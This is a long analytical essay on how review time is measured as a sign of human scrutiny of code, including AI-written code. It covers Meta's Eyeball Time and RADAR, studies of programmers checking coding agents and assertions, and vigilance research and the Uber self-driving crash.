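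Meta's post also describes features that made review faster. One offers reviewers another diff as soon as they finish one, much as streaming services move viewers on to the next episode, and it increased daily review actions by 17%. Another, a chat bot that reminds reviewers about stale diffs, cut average Time In Review by 7%. The post gives no Eyeball Time results for either, although the first is a good example of why a guardrail is needed, since it encourages people to review one diff after another.

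### How Meta records looking time

Meta does not appear to have disclosed how it measures Eyeball Time. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, call the measure TimeSpent and define it as time spent on the review page. They mention "sophisticated tracking" of how long engineers look at a web page, but don't describe the tracking. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, defines Eyeball Time as "active time", which suggests that Meta excludes some idle time.

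These descriptions don't specify the idle cut-off, which inputs count as activity, how Meta treats diffs open in several tabs, or whether it counts time spent studying the code in a separate editor. As the clinicians' logs showed, such choices can change a total severalfold.

The same data influences who gets asked to review. In one system for recommending reviewers that Rigby and colleagues tested, the most influential input was how long a candidate had spent looking at the author's earlier diffs. A later version treated time spent reviewing in the past week as workload and favoured people with less of it. If idle time counts, an engineer who habitually leaves diffs open could appear busier and more familiar with a colleague's work than they are.

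### The reviewer-assignment experiments

Rigby and colleagues ran three randomised experiments on how Meta chooses reviewers. The first, on 82,000 diffs in spring 2022, tested a faster and more accurate recommender. The second, on 28,000 authors in winter 2023, tested a way to spread the work more evenly. Neither produced a statistically significant change in Time In Review or looking time.

The third experiment covered diffs that authors had assigned to a team instead of a person. Meta suspected a bystander effect, in which everyone on the team assumes someone else will review the diff. For half of 12,500 authors, the software randomly picked one of the top three recommended reviewers and assigned the diff to that person. Time In Review fell by 11.6%, with no statistically significant change in looking time (p = 0.37). Meta then adopted the method for all diffs assigned only to a team.

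The simplest explanation is that diffs waited less because somebody knew they were responsible. The looking-time result makes it unlikely that the whole gain came from reviewers approving diffs without reading them. But a p-value of 0.37 means only that the data are compatible with no change in looking time. The paper doesn't give the size of the difference or a confidence interval, so we can't tell how large a fall the experiment could have missed.

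A later trial at Meta shows that the measure can detect fairly small effects. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and drafts code to fix the problem. When reviewers could see these drafts, looking time rose by 6.7% (the paper's text gives 5.5%) and Time In Review by 5.5%. The researchers found that reviewers were checking the AI's fixes. They treated the increase as a regression and withdrew the feature. In a second trial, they collapsed the drafts on reviewers' screens and left the code's authors to decide whether to use them, and neither measure rose significantly.

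Meta had a sensible reason for the change, since the author was supposed to apply the fix and could check it. But it had introduced Eyeball Time to catch reviewers who looked too little, and here it used the measure to remove something that made them look longer. Reviewers may look longer because they are checking more carefully or because they are doing unnecessary work, and Eyeball Time alone doesn't distinguish the two.

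### What an unchanged average can hide

The average time per diff can stay the same while reviewers become less careful. Suppose a reviewer used to spend five minutes on each of ten diffs. Now the reviewer spends five minutes on each of five diffs and one minute on each of four, and leaves the last open for 21 minutes while answering email. The total is still 50 minutes, so the average is still five.

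Whether Eyeball Time could be wrong in this way depends on its undisclosed idle rule. Chartbeat's rule would count almost none of the 21 minutes. Ango Hub's default would count about five minutes, so hiding the same amount of skimming would take several absences.

Randomisation removes part of the problem. If reviewers in both groups leave windows open equally often, the idle time cancels out when Meta compares them. It doesn't cancel out if the intervention changes how often they do so. An engineer who gets a personal assignment might open the diff immediately to see what it is, leave it in a tab and return to it later. The extra idle time could then conceal a fall in reading time. The results don't show that this happened, but an unchanged average can't rule it out.

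Eyeball Time also adds up the time of everyone who looked at a diff. Two team members who glance at it for three minutes each count the same as one who reads it for six, although the single reader probably understands it better. Paraspatki and colleagues found that an extra reviewer may add little to the total. In a randomised trial on 15,794 diffs that a model had rated most likely to cause faults, Meta assigned an additional reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without the right approval. Reviewers' comments increased by 6.18%, but Eyeball Time rose by only 0.97%. An extra person who looked for as long as everyone else combined would have doubled it. Many of the added reviewers may have barely looked, or the original reviewers may have looked less because someone else was reviewing too.

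In a second trial, Meta changed only how it chose the additional reviewer, giving more weight to recent experience with the code. Eyeball Time rose by 10.79%, but the total number of comments did not change significantly. The rise could be due to chance, because its p-value was 0.04 and the trial tested about a dozen measures. If it is real, reviewers who know the code may be more willing to read it closely, and counting comments would not detect that.

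### Twice the lines in the same time

An unchanged average looking time can also be misleading if the size of diffs changes. This matters when a company compares looking time from one year to the next, particularly if AI tools are making diffs longer. Size should not have biased the reviewer-assignment experiments, because random assignment gives both groups a similar mix of large and small diffs.

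*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines of code per diff landed by a human rose by 105.9% in a year. Diffs per developer rose by 51%, and the paper attributes more than 80% of that increase to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't say by how much.

If reviewers looked at the average diff for as long as before, the time they spent per line would be

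1 / 2.059 ≈ 0.49

of its earlier value, a fall of about 51%. Eyeball Time per diff would be exactly the same, so the guardrail would show no problem.

Suppose the average diff used to have 100 lines and get five minutes of looking time. The table shows what happens to a diff that now has 206 lines, depending on what stays constant. The last column gives the total looking time that one developer's diffs require, compared with a year earlier.

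| What stays constant | Per diff | Per line | Total per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 min | 3.0 s | 1.0 times |
| Looking time per diff | 5 min | 1.5 s | 1.5 times |
| Total looking time per developer | 3 min 19 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 times |
| Looking time per line | 10 min 18 s | 3.0 s | 3.1 times |

Meta would need about three times as much reviewing time per developer as the year before to give every line the same attention. If reviewing time per developer had not grown, each line would get about a third as much attention. These figures assume that people review every diff and that both growth rates apply to the same diffs, which is only roughly true.

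Meta has not published Eyeball Time for this period, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest. Lines also differ in how much attention they need. If an AI agent adds 100 lines of repetitive tests, a reviewer may safely skim them, so halving the time per line would not halve the scrutiny. But a company that uses looking time as a guardrail should at least report it separately for small and large changes. Otherwise, as changes get larger, the check will weaken while the average stays the same.

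### When software approves the change

In 2022, Meta wrote that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception". It now lands some diffs without human review, using a system called RADAR. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had examined more than 535,000 diffs and landed more than 331,000 of them.

RADAR first checks where a diff came from and excludes certain kinds, such as changes to open-source code. For most of the rest, a model estimates how likely the diff is to cause a production incident. In some parts of the company, diffs from AI tools with a good safety record qualify if their risk is in the lower half, while those from other AI tools face a threshold of 20%. For human-written diffs, the default is the lowest 5%. A language model then reviews the code and rejects the diff if it finds any sign of risk or if its confidence is below 8 out of 10. Some human-written diffs can land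 immediately and get a human review later, and those that pass a stricter test need no human review. Diffs by AI tools land after a delay in which a person can still object.

RADAR-reviewed diffs had one-third the reversal rate of other diffs and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents. But RADAR picks diffs because they look safe, so they should cause fewer problems even if the automatic review catches nothing. A fairer test would compare them with human-reviewed diffs that had the same risk score and the same kind of source.

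Automatic approval also changes the average time people spend on the diffs they still review. If reviewers spend one minute on each of five simple diffs and nine minutes on each of five difficult ones, the average is five minutes. Once software approves the simple diffs, the average rises to nine minutes, which a company could mistake for more careful review even though reviewers spend no longer on any diff.

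The researchers report that the median "diff review wall time" was 35% lower for RADAR's diffs than for human-reviewed ones. This measure combines waiting and reviewing, so it doesn't show how much human looking time RADAR saved. They also claim that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may have meant that human-reviewed diffs took several times as long to close.

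### How often people still review the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much human review can decline when AI tools produce more code. It covers 196,212 pull requests at another company, an unnamed business-software firm, between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They reached the target in the tenth month.

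Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the 89% share also held in early 2025, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold.

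Human reviews also became less likely to include a comment. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without commenting stayed near 50%. These silent approvals therefore rose from a little over half of human-reviewed pull requests to about 70%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals.

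A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, and He and colleagues didn't measure how long reviewers looked. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for close reading and dealt with the rest quickly. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work declined slightly, and developers were not disproportionately likely to open bug fixes after their AI-written changes. The researchers regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems.

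An average looking time for reviewed changes would leave out the 32% of changes that no person reviewed. If reviewers spent five minutes on each change they opened, the average over all changes would have fallen from about 4.5 minutes to 3.4. A company that reports looking time should also report how many changes nobody looked at.

### Why a longer review may be a longer queue

Software companies often publish figures for "review time" or "review duration" that are poor measures of looking time. In *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023) describe several common measures, including the time to a first response, to acceptance and to merge. All of these are elapsed times. The 75 engineers they surveyed considered time to merge the most useful, which makes sense if the aim is to get code to customers quickly.

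In the earlier example, the time from publication to merge was 7 hours 10 minutes. If the reviewer had opened the first version a day later, it would have been 31 hours 10 minutes, more than four times as long, with the same ten minutes of reading. A report that reviews now take four times as long might therefore reflect longer waits, though many readers would take it to mean that engineers are examining AI-written code more closely.

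Companies that sell development tools benefit from showing that review is a bottleneck or that their product removes one, so their reports need particular care. Kudrjavets and Rastogi note that GitLab, one such company, measures the time from the first version of a change to its merge, which includes waiting for a reviewer and waiting for the author. That figure may be accurate, but it measures delivery speed. To support a claim about scrutiny, a vendor should provide looking times and explain how it recorded them.

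Even measuring from the first human review doesn't isolate looking time. He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge or closure, after adjusting for author, month and size. In the example above, this measure would run from the reviewer's first comment at 13:06 to 16:10, so it would include the author's two hours of revision but miss the reviewer's first six minutes of reading. If a reviewer read a change for an hour and approved it without commenting first, and the author merged it immediately, the recorded time would be close to zero.

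AI-written pull requests got about 9% more human comments, so reviewers may have engaged with them somewhat more. The extra time alone doesn't show this, because it could have been spent reading, revising the code or waiting for someone to return to it.

The company's review process later appeared to recover. At the peak, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, and this figure fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a human comment, however, it stayed around 73 hours, compared with about 63 before the surge in AI-written code. He and colleagues conclude that the company caught up by letting more changes skip human review, without making human review faster.

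## Programmers overseeing coding agents: what a pause means

Programmers now do much of their checking of AI-written code before anyone opens a pull request. They ask a coding agent for a change, wait while it edits files and runs commands, look at the result and type the next request. The agent's log has a timestamp for every request and step, but the time the programmer spent looking appears only as a gap before the next request.

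### What a gap in an agent's log contains

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, analysed 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, in their daily research. The researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, wanted to make agents cheaper to run, but one of their measures resembles a review time. It is the gap between a user's message and whatever the log recorded just before it:

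gap = t(user message) − t(previous recorded event)

The paper calls this "human thinking", which made up 92.3% of all session time. The median gap was 1.4 minutes, but the mean was 46.7 minutes because one gap in a hundred lasted longer than 13.9 hours. When the researchers capped each gap at one hour, the share fell to 64.3% and the average time per session fell from 7.6 hours to 1.2. So about five-sixths of this time came more than an hour into a gap, when few people can still have been reading.

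The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, has since added sessions up to July 2026. In this larger collection, the median gap is about 86 seconds, and the longest is 31 days, after which someone resumed the session. Between 70% and 80% of the gaps ended within five minutes, but they made up less than 3% of the total gap time. Gaps of more than an hour made up about 90% of it.

The website has also changed how it defines these gaps. It used to measure from the model's last output to the next message that triggered a response, which left out messages that triggered no response and some of the time after Codex's output. This made Codex users' waiting time too low, and the missing time was counted as an unexplained "Other". Under the current rule, gaps make up about 90% of session time for Claude and 94% for Codex. The website doesn't give the old percentages, but anyone comparing an old Codex figure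 with a new one could easily mistake the change in definition for programmers taking longer to reply.

Suppose an agent finishes at 14:00 and the programmer sends the next message at 14:12. The programmer may have spent those twelve minutes reading the new code, trying out the program, supervising a second agent, typing a long request or getting coffee. The log would look the same in each case, so the gap, like any elapsed time, is only an upper limit on how long the programmer attended to the agent's output.

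Programmers also do some of their review outside the gaps. They can read code while the agent is still writing it, but SyFI Trace Atlas counts all the time from the request to the agent's final output, an average of 4.3 minutes, as the agent's response time. A programmer who reads the final result, likes it and closes the session sends no further message, so there is no gap to measure. The median session had a single request and no "human thinking" time, so for at least half of the sessions the data can't show how long anyone looked at the agent's output.

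### Silent defects and quiet minutes

To interpret a pause, researchers need to know whether the programmer caught the agent's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an agent's work and recorded what 36 people did about them. Six rated themselves as beginners in Python, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced.

Each participant completed six short programming tasks with an agent that edited the code directly. The agent wrote correct code in two of the tasks. In two others, its code contained a *silent defect*, which the automatic checks did not catch. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. The code had to pass the checks before participants could hand it in, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on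 their own examples and question the agent.

One task was to add up gym members' charges and subtract their refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds. The example supplied with the task might not expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they are products of the averages above them.

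| | Defect fixed (28 tasks) | Defect not fixed (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 10.8 min | 5.8 min |
| Share of time without typing | 62.2% | 42.5% |
| Time without typing | 6.7 min | 2.5 min |
| Remaining time | 4.1 min | 3.3 min |

More than four of the five extra minutes passed without typing, so a timer that counted only typing time would have shown a difference of about 45 seconds. Keystroke rate, number of deletions and cursor speed did not distinguish the two groups.

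Idle detection has a serious problem if reviewers find errors while they sit still and think. A timer that removes time without input would then remove the most useful part of the review, and the times recorded for careful and careless reviewers would differ little.

### How far the inference holds

The experiment measured time without typing, which can include other input such as scrolling through the code with a mouse. Most idle timers would have counted a participant who was scrolling as active. The experiment can't show how many useful minutes an idle timer would have deleted, because that also depends on the timer's cut-off, and the experiment did not test a particular timer.

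Repairs are a bigger difficulty. A participant who noticed a defect then had to fix it, usually by asking the agent and running the checks again. Suppose a participant is about to hand in the work after 5.8 minutes, notices the defect and spends five more minutes getting it fixed, only 45 seconds of them typing. The total is 10.8 minutes, about 62% of it without typing, which matches the averages for the successful tasks. Yet this participant read no more before noticing the defect than those who missed it.

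Participants probably spent some of the quiet time waiting for the agent to reply, and the paper does not mention subtracting it. People don't necessarily check anything during such waits. In interviews before the experiment, one person described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked. A better comparison would measure the time until the participant first recognised the defect, excluding the time when the agent was working.

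The study also covered only 71 tasks, two for most participants, and six kinds of silent defect. Tasks that took longer were still much more likely to end in a fix after the researchers adjusted for the round, the task's position and repeated observations of the same person. But that adjustment cannot separate time spent checking from time spent on repairs, and it does not show that making people take longer would help them find more defects.

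In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) avoided the repair problem because their participants had nothing to fix. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. The 86 programmers looked at short Python functions with AI-written assertions and judged whether each assertion was correct. The table gives the programmers' average response times in seconds.

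| | Right judgement | Wrong judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct assertion | 103.4 | 108.4 |
| Incorrect assertion | 123.0 | 97.1 |

Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion took 27% longer than those who accepted it, which suggests that finding an error takes extra time even when nobody has to fix it. In the agent experiment, the tasks in which participants fixed the defect took 86% longer, but the two experiments are too different to treat the difference between these figures as repair time.

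Programmers took 103.4 seconds on average to accept a correct assertion and 97.1 seconds to accept an incorrect one. An auditor who sees that a programmer accepted an assertion, but doesn't know whether it was correct, could not use a six-second difference in averages to pick out the bad approvals.

Programmers may also spend the extra time after they already suspect that something is wrong. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where the programmers decided that an assertion was wrong, they worked through an example that would break it. In 14 of those 18, they did so to confirm a doubt they already had. If that is typical, a long review is partly a sign that the reviewer has noticed something, and keeping a reviewer who has noticed nothing on the page for another 26 seconds will not help much.

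Programmers took longer when an assertion came with an AI-written comment explaining it, but the comments did not make them more accurate overall. They took an estimated 94 seconds without a comment and between 105 and 115 seconds with one. When the comment left out part of what the assertion checked, 54.3% of judgements were right, compared with 62.7% when there was no comment. That difference may be due to chance, but programmers were significantly more confident with the incomplete comments than with none.

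The evidence supports treating a pause as unknown, as Iyamu's format does with gaps in its records, rather than assuming that pauses are good. Deleting a pause makes an assumption about the reviewer that neither experiment supports.

### Where the checking broke down

Most of the participants who missed silent defects did check the agent's work. Dissanayake and colleagues went through the prompts, test runs and edits in all 71 tasks to see how far each person got. The 43 failures break down as follows:

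| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

The 23 general checks are the most worrying group. A programmer who asks the agent to "check" its code and waits for the answer adds minutes to the recorded time and looks conscientious, but may learn nothing about the refunds. The agent can also write tests for the programmer to run, but these are useful only if the programmer understands which requirements they cover and which they leave out.

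Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 tasks, and fixed it in 26 of them (74%). In the other 36 tasks they fixed only two (6%). Whether they produced such evidence separated fixed from unfixed defects much more sharply than time on the task did, partly because people rarely find an error that none of their tests expose. This measure is hard to use outside an experiment, since the researchers could recognise a revealing test because they had planted the defect.

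The difference between searching and spending time also shows up in theory. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from the mathematics of search, in which the chance of finding a defect within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time needed to find an existing defect. If κ is five minutes, a five-minute check finds the defect 63% of the time and a ten-minute check finds it 86% of the time. The formula assumes that the reviewer keeps searching in a way that could find the defect. Someone who reruns an example without refunds will never find the billing defect, however long they spend on that test. Lijo tested the model's predictions on AI reviewers, and how well they describe people is still unknown.

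The value of κ must also vary widely from one defect to another. In the billing task, nine of 12 participants fixed the defect, and the average time was 6.1 minutes. In another task, code meant to merge overlapping class times also wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on that task, but only one of 12 fixed the defect. A manager who judged the reviews by time alone would rank the second set above the first.

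Python experience was a better predictor of how many silent defects programmers fixed. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions had fared. They checked beyond the required minimum in about 92% of tasks in both rounds. But the share who tested something related to the task's own requirements rose from 50% to 63%, and the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. The clearest improvement was in recognising defects, which counting tests would not have shown.

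A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the second group had only six people, so this is at most a hint that one success is enough to restore a reviewer's trust.

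### Confidence, gaze and heartbeat

Like time, reviewers' own confidence seems to be a poor guide to whether they have caught an error. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in their solution after every task. Participants failed to fix a silent defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of these (79%) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed between rounds, from 4.17 to 4.09, even though they had seen their results. In a study by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers recognised 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones, about the same as guessing, yet their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 in both cases.

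Asking how *thoroughly* people had checked worked somewhat better. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. However, they gave the ratings after the task, when having just fixed a defect gave them good reason to feel thorough. The ratings were also useful only for comparing the same person's reviews, since people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than others. Reviewers would also have a reason to inflate their ratings if a manager used them.

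Body sensors did no better. Smart glasses tracked where participants looked, and a watch recorded their heart and breathing. Across all silent-defect tasks, participants' eyes came to rest 147 times a minute when they fixed the defect and 167 times a minute when they missed it. But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, the eyes came to rest about seven more times a minute on the task they got right. The overall difference therefore probably reflected who the participants were rather than how well they were checking. The watch's measures did not distinguish fixed defects from missed ones, and the pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use.

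Even a direct record of someone looking at code is hard to interpret. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without. Participants looked longer at code with the label. For one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%.

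The distance participants' eyes jumped between rests did not change. Short jumps indicate detailed reading and long ones indicate skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly, although many said that they had. That may be too harsh, because someone who reads a difficult line twice makes the same short jumps as someone who reads it once, and may spot the mistake on the second reading. The researchers planted faults in the files but chose not to measure whether participants found them, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra time was useful. An earlier eye-tracking study that they cite, by Chandrika and colleagues, found that people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, but time spent looking at the faulty lines is a much more specific measure than time spent with the file open.

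### When a faster check is a better one

Review time also depends on how easily reviewers can find the evidence. Coding agents leave long records of their steps, and a programmer looking for an agent's mistake may have to scroll through all of them. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, a tool that displays these records visually. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten questions about real agent sessions, using either VibeTrace or the ordinary logs of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. They took 44.0 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 99.7 seconds with the logs, and the paper reports that VibeTrace also helped them locate errors more effectively.

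The people who designed VibeTrace also tested it, with only 20 participants. But the result makes sense, because people reading a raw log spend much of their time finding the relevant step rather than judging it. If a company had timed people using ordinary logs and set its minimum time for a proper check at 60 seconds, the average answer with VibeTrace would fall below that minimum. The company would need to time competent reviewers again whenever it changed the display. Otherwise, it would end up investigating people who were faster because they had a better tool.

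## Safety drivers and baggage screeners: attention over a long watch

Unlike a programmer reviewing an agent's code, a person supervising a moving machine may have nothing to do for hours except watch for a failure. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel, when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

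*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, on a self-driving test car that hit a pedestrian. By the time of the crash, the car had been on public roads for almost 39 minutes and moving for 31.5 of them. A camera inside the car showed that the driver spent 34% of the moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. A television show was streaming on her account for the whole trip.

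The driver's longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same road. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Her final look down began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds, while the car travelled about 330 feet, so she looked up with one second left. The software detected the woman the car hit 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design left emergency braking to the driver. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

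The driver was in her seat throughout, so a presence timer would have counted all 39 minutes. A timer based on input would have been no better. She last touched the car's tablet 19 minutes before the crash, and nothing on it needed a response after that. With a five-minute idle cut-off, she would have counted as idle for the last 14 minutes, but so would a driver who watched the road the whole time. The tablet's log was useful afterwards for checking her account. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the log showed no input.

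Uber already had the evidence it needed to spot the problem. It banned phone use and had a camera pointed at every driver, but managers rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers using phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked this driver's recordings, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

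The NTSB blamed her distraction partly on *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Improving the software can make this problem worse, because people who see few failures are less likely to notice the next one.

### Why detection falls during a watch

Research on this kind of failure began in the Second World War, when British radar operators on long flights missed more and more submarines as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth recreated the task in a laboratory and published his results in 1948. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a pointer that moved around a blank dial one step a second and skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every 100 movements. Participants had to report each skip during a session of one hour, two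 hours, or two half-hours with a 30-minute break between them.

Participants missed many more skips after the first half hour. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on tank crews and similar teams, estimates that accuracy fell by about 10% after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. A break restored performance completely. A telephone message after an hour, urging participants to try harder, also restored it for a while, although waiting for the call had made them worse overall.

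Psychologists still disagree about why performance declines over a long watch. Depletion theories hold that watching for something rare is hard work and uses up a mental resource that only rest can restore. Underload theories hold that the task offers too little stimulation, so people get bored and think about something else. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence for both. Harder tasks and lack of sleep can steepen the decline, as depletion theories predict, but making a task more varied or engaging sometimes improves performance. In one experiment people did best with an intermediate load, though other studies have not always found this. Mackworth's findings are also mixed, since performance recovered after a break, as depletion theories predict, but also after a phone call, which doesn't fit those theories.

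Newer theories suggest that people keep the same mental resources but gradually devote less of them to a task that offers little reward. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tested this idea with feedback, which might encourage people but can't give them rest. In the first experiment, 595 students watched characters flash on a screen for 40 milliseconds each and pressed a key when the character was a zero rather than a D or a backward D. Everyone had a ten-second pause after each block of 90 characters, and half also saw their accuracy. According to the researchers' model, the share of zeros the students caught fell by about 13 percentage points over nine minutes without feedback, but only about two with it.

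A second experiment, twice as long, gave a similar result. A third, with 281 students at another university, found no benefit from feedback. Those students did better overall, and Robison and colleagues suspected that differences between the groups of students explained the result. Feedback is therefore promising but not dependable. One character in six was a zero, whereas most reviewers or safety drivers would see a serious error far less often.

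There is also no standard number of minutes after which attention fails. Older research collected in *Vigilance and Target Detection* found that the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. A demanding task can bring it on within a few minutes, as in the nine-minute experiment. But these are group averages, and Hemmerich and colleagues report that few individuals follow the average curve and some studies find no decline. One critic, Hancock, argues that the decline results largely from forcing people to do dull laboratory tasks. But studies of automated driving and military surveillance have also found it, while a study of people reading mammograms, where the stakes are high, did not.

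After the crash, Uber limited drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift, with a break after two. Mackworth's longest session also lasted two hours, and most of the decline in detection came in the first half hour. Driving is more varied than watching a pointer, so the comparison is rough, but the experiments give little reason to think a two-hour watch is safe.

Vigilance research explains only part of what happened in Tempe. Mackworth's participants were trying to see the skips, whereas the driver had a television show playing before she reached a public road. Her longest look away came about 15 minutes into the trip on public roads. The research is a good reason not to rely on one person to watch a system that seldom fails, but it doesn't show that she would have stayed attentive on a shorter trip.

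### Missing what is rarely there

Detection can also be poor at the start of a watch if people don't expect to find anything. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Some of these misses may have been slips of the finger. When people in a later experiment could correct their last response, they caught many of their mistakes. Such corrections are possible only if the searcher has noticed the target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises evidence that rarity also makes people less willing to report a target, so false alarms fall along with correct detections, and makes them give up sooner when they haven't found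 one.

The second effect is directly relevant to review times. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct AI outputs may spend less time on each one because searching has seldom turned up an error. The shorter times would be a warning sign even if the reviewer did not mean to be less careful. Improving the AI could shorten review times in this way, because it would make errors rarer.

The problem gets worse when the target is extremely rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the searchers were playing a game in which they had to find 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The items may have differed in other ways,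 such as how easy they were to see. Still, the result suggests that reviewers can have a high overall detection rate while missing most of the unusual errors.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, described in *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, mammogram readers missed 30% of the cancers when the images were mixed into their ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. Since the cancers were the same, harder images can't explain the difference.

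### Alerters, steering wheels and cameras

Vehicles have several ways to check that a driver is present, and they differ in how much they reveal about attention. A train alerter sounds or flashes when the driver hasn't touched the controls for a set time, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond. It works much like a prompt in review software that asks whether someone is still there, though failing to respond has more serious consequences. The alerter protects well against a driver collapsing, but a response is much weaker evidence that the driver is watching the track.

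Hemmerich and colleagues draw a distinction that helps explain why. *Arousal vigilance* is the ability to keep responding quickly to a signal that always calls for a response. *Executive vigilance* is the ability to pick out a rare, critical signal from many harmless ones. An alerter tests the first, but noticing a pedestrian or a wrong AI output requires the second. Caffeine, exercise and brain stimulation have affected the two differently in experiments, so someone could do well on one and badly on the other.

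Habit probably widens the gap between answering an alerter and watching the track. If an alerter required a response every minute, a driver who touched nothing else would press the button 480 times in an eight-hour shift. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which people practised a task over several hundred trials until it became automatic. Their performance then held steady through a long session, while performance on tasks that needed deliberate thought declined. The experiment didn't involve trains, but it suggests that a driver could keep answering an alerter on time while noticing less and less outside.

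Cars with driver assistance often check for hands on the steering wheel by sensing touch or the small forces that hands exert. But a driver can easily keep a hand on the wheel while watching television. In Uber's cars, such a sensor would also have failed to detect drivers who were following instructions, because the company told them to keep their hands hovering above the wheel. After a 2016 crash in Florida involving driver assistance, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged.

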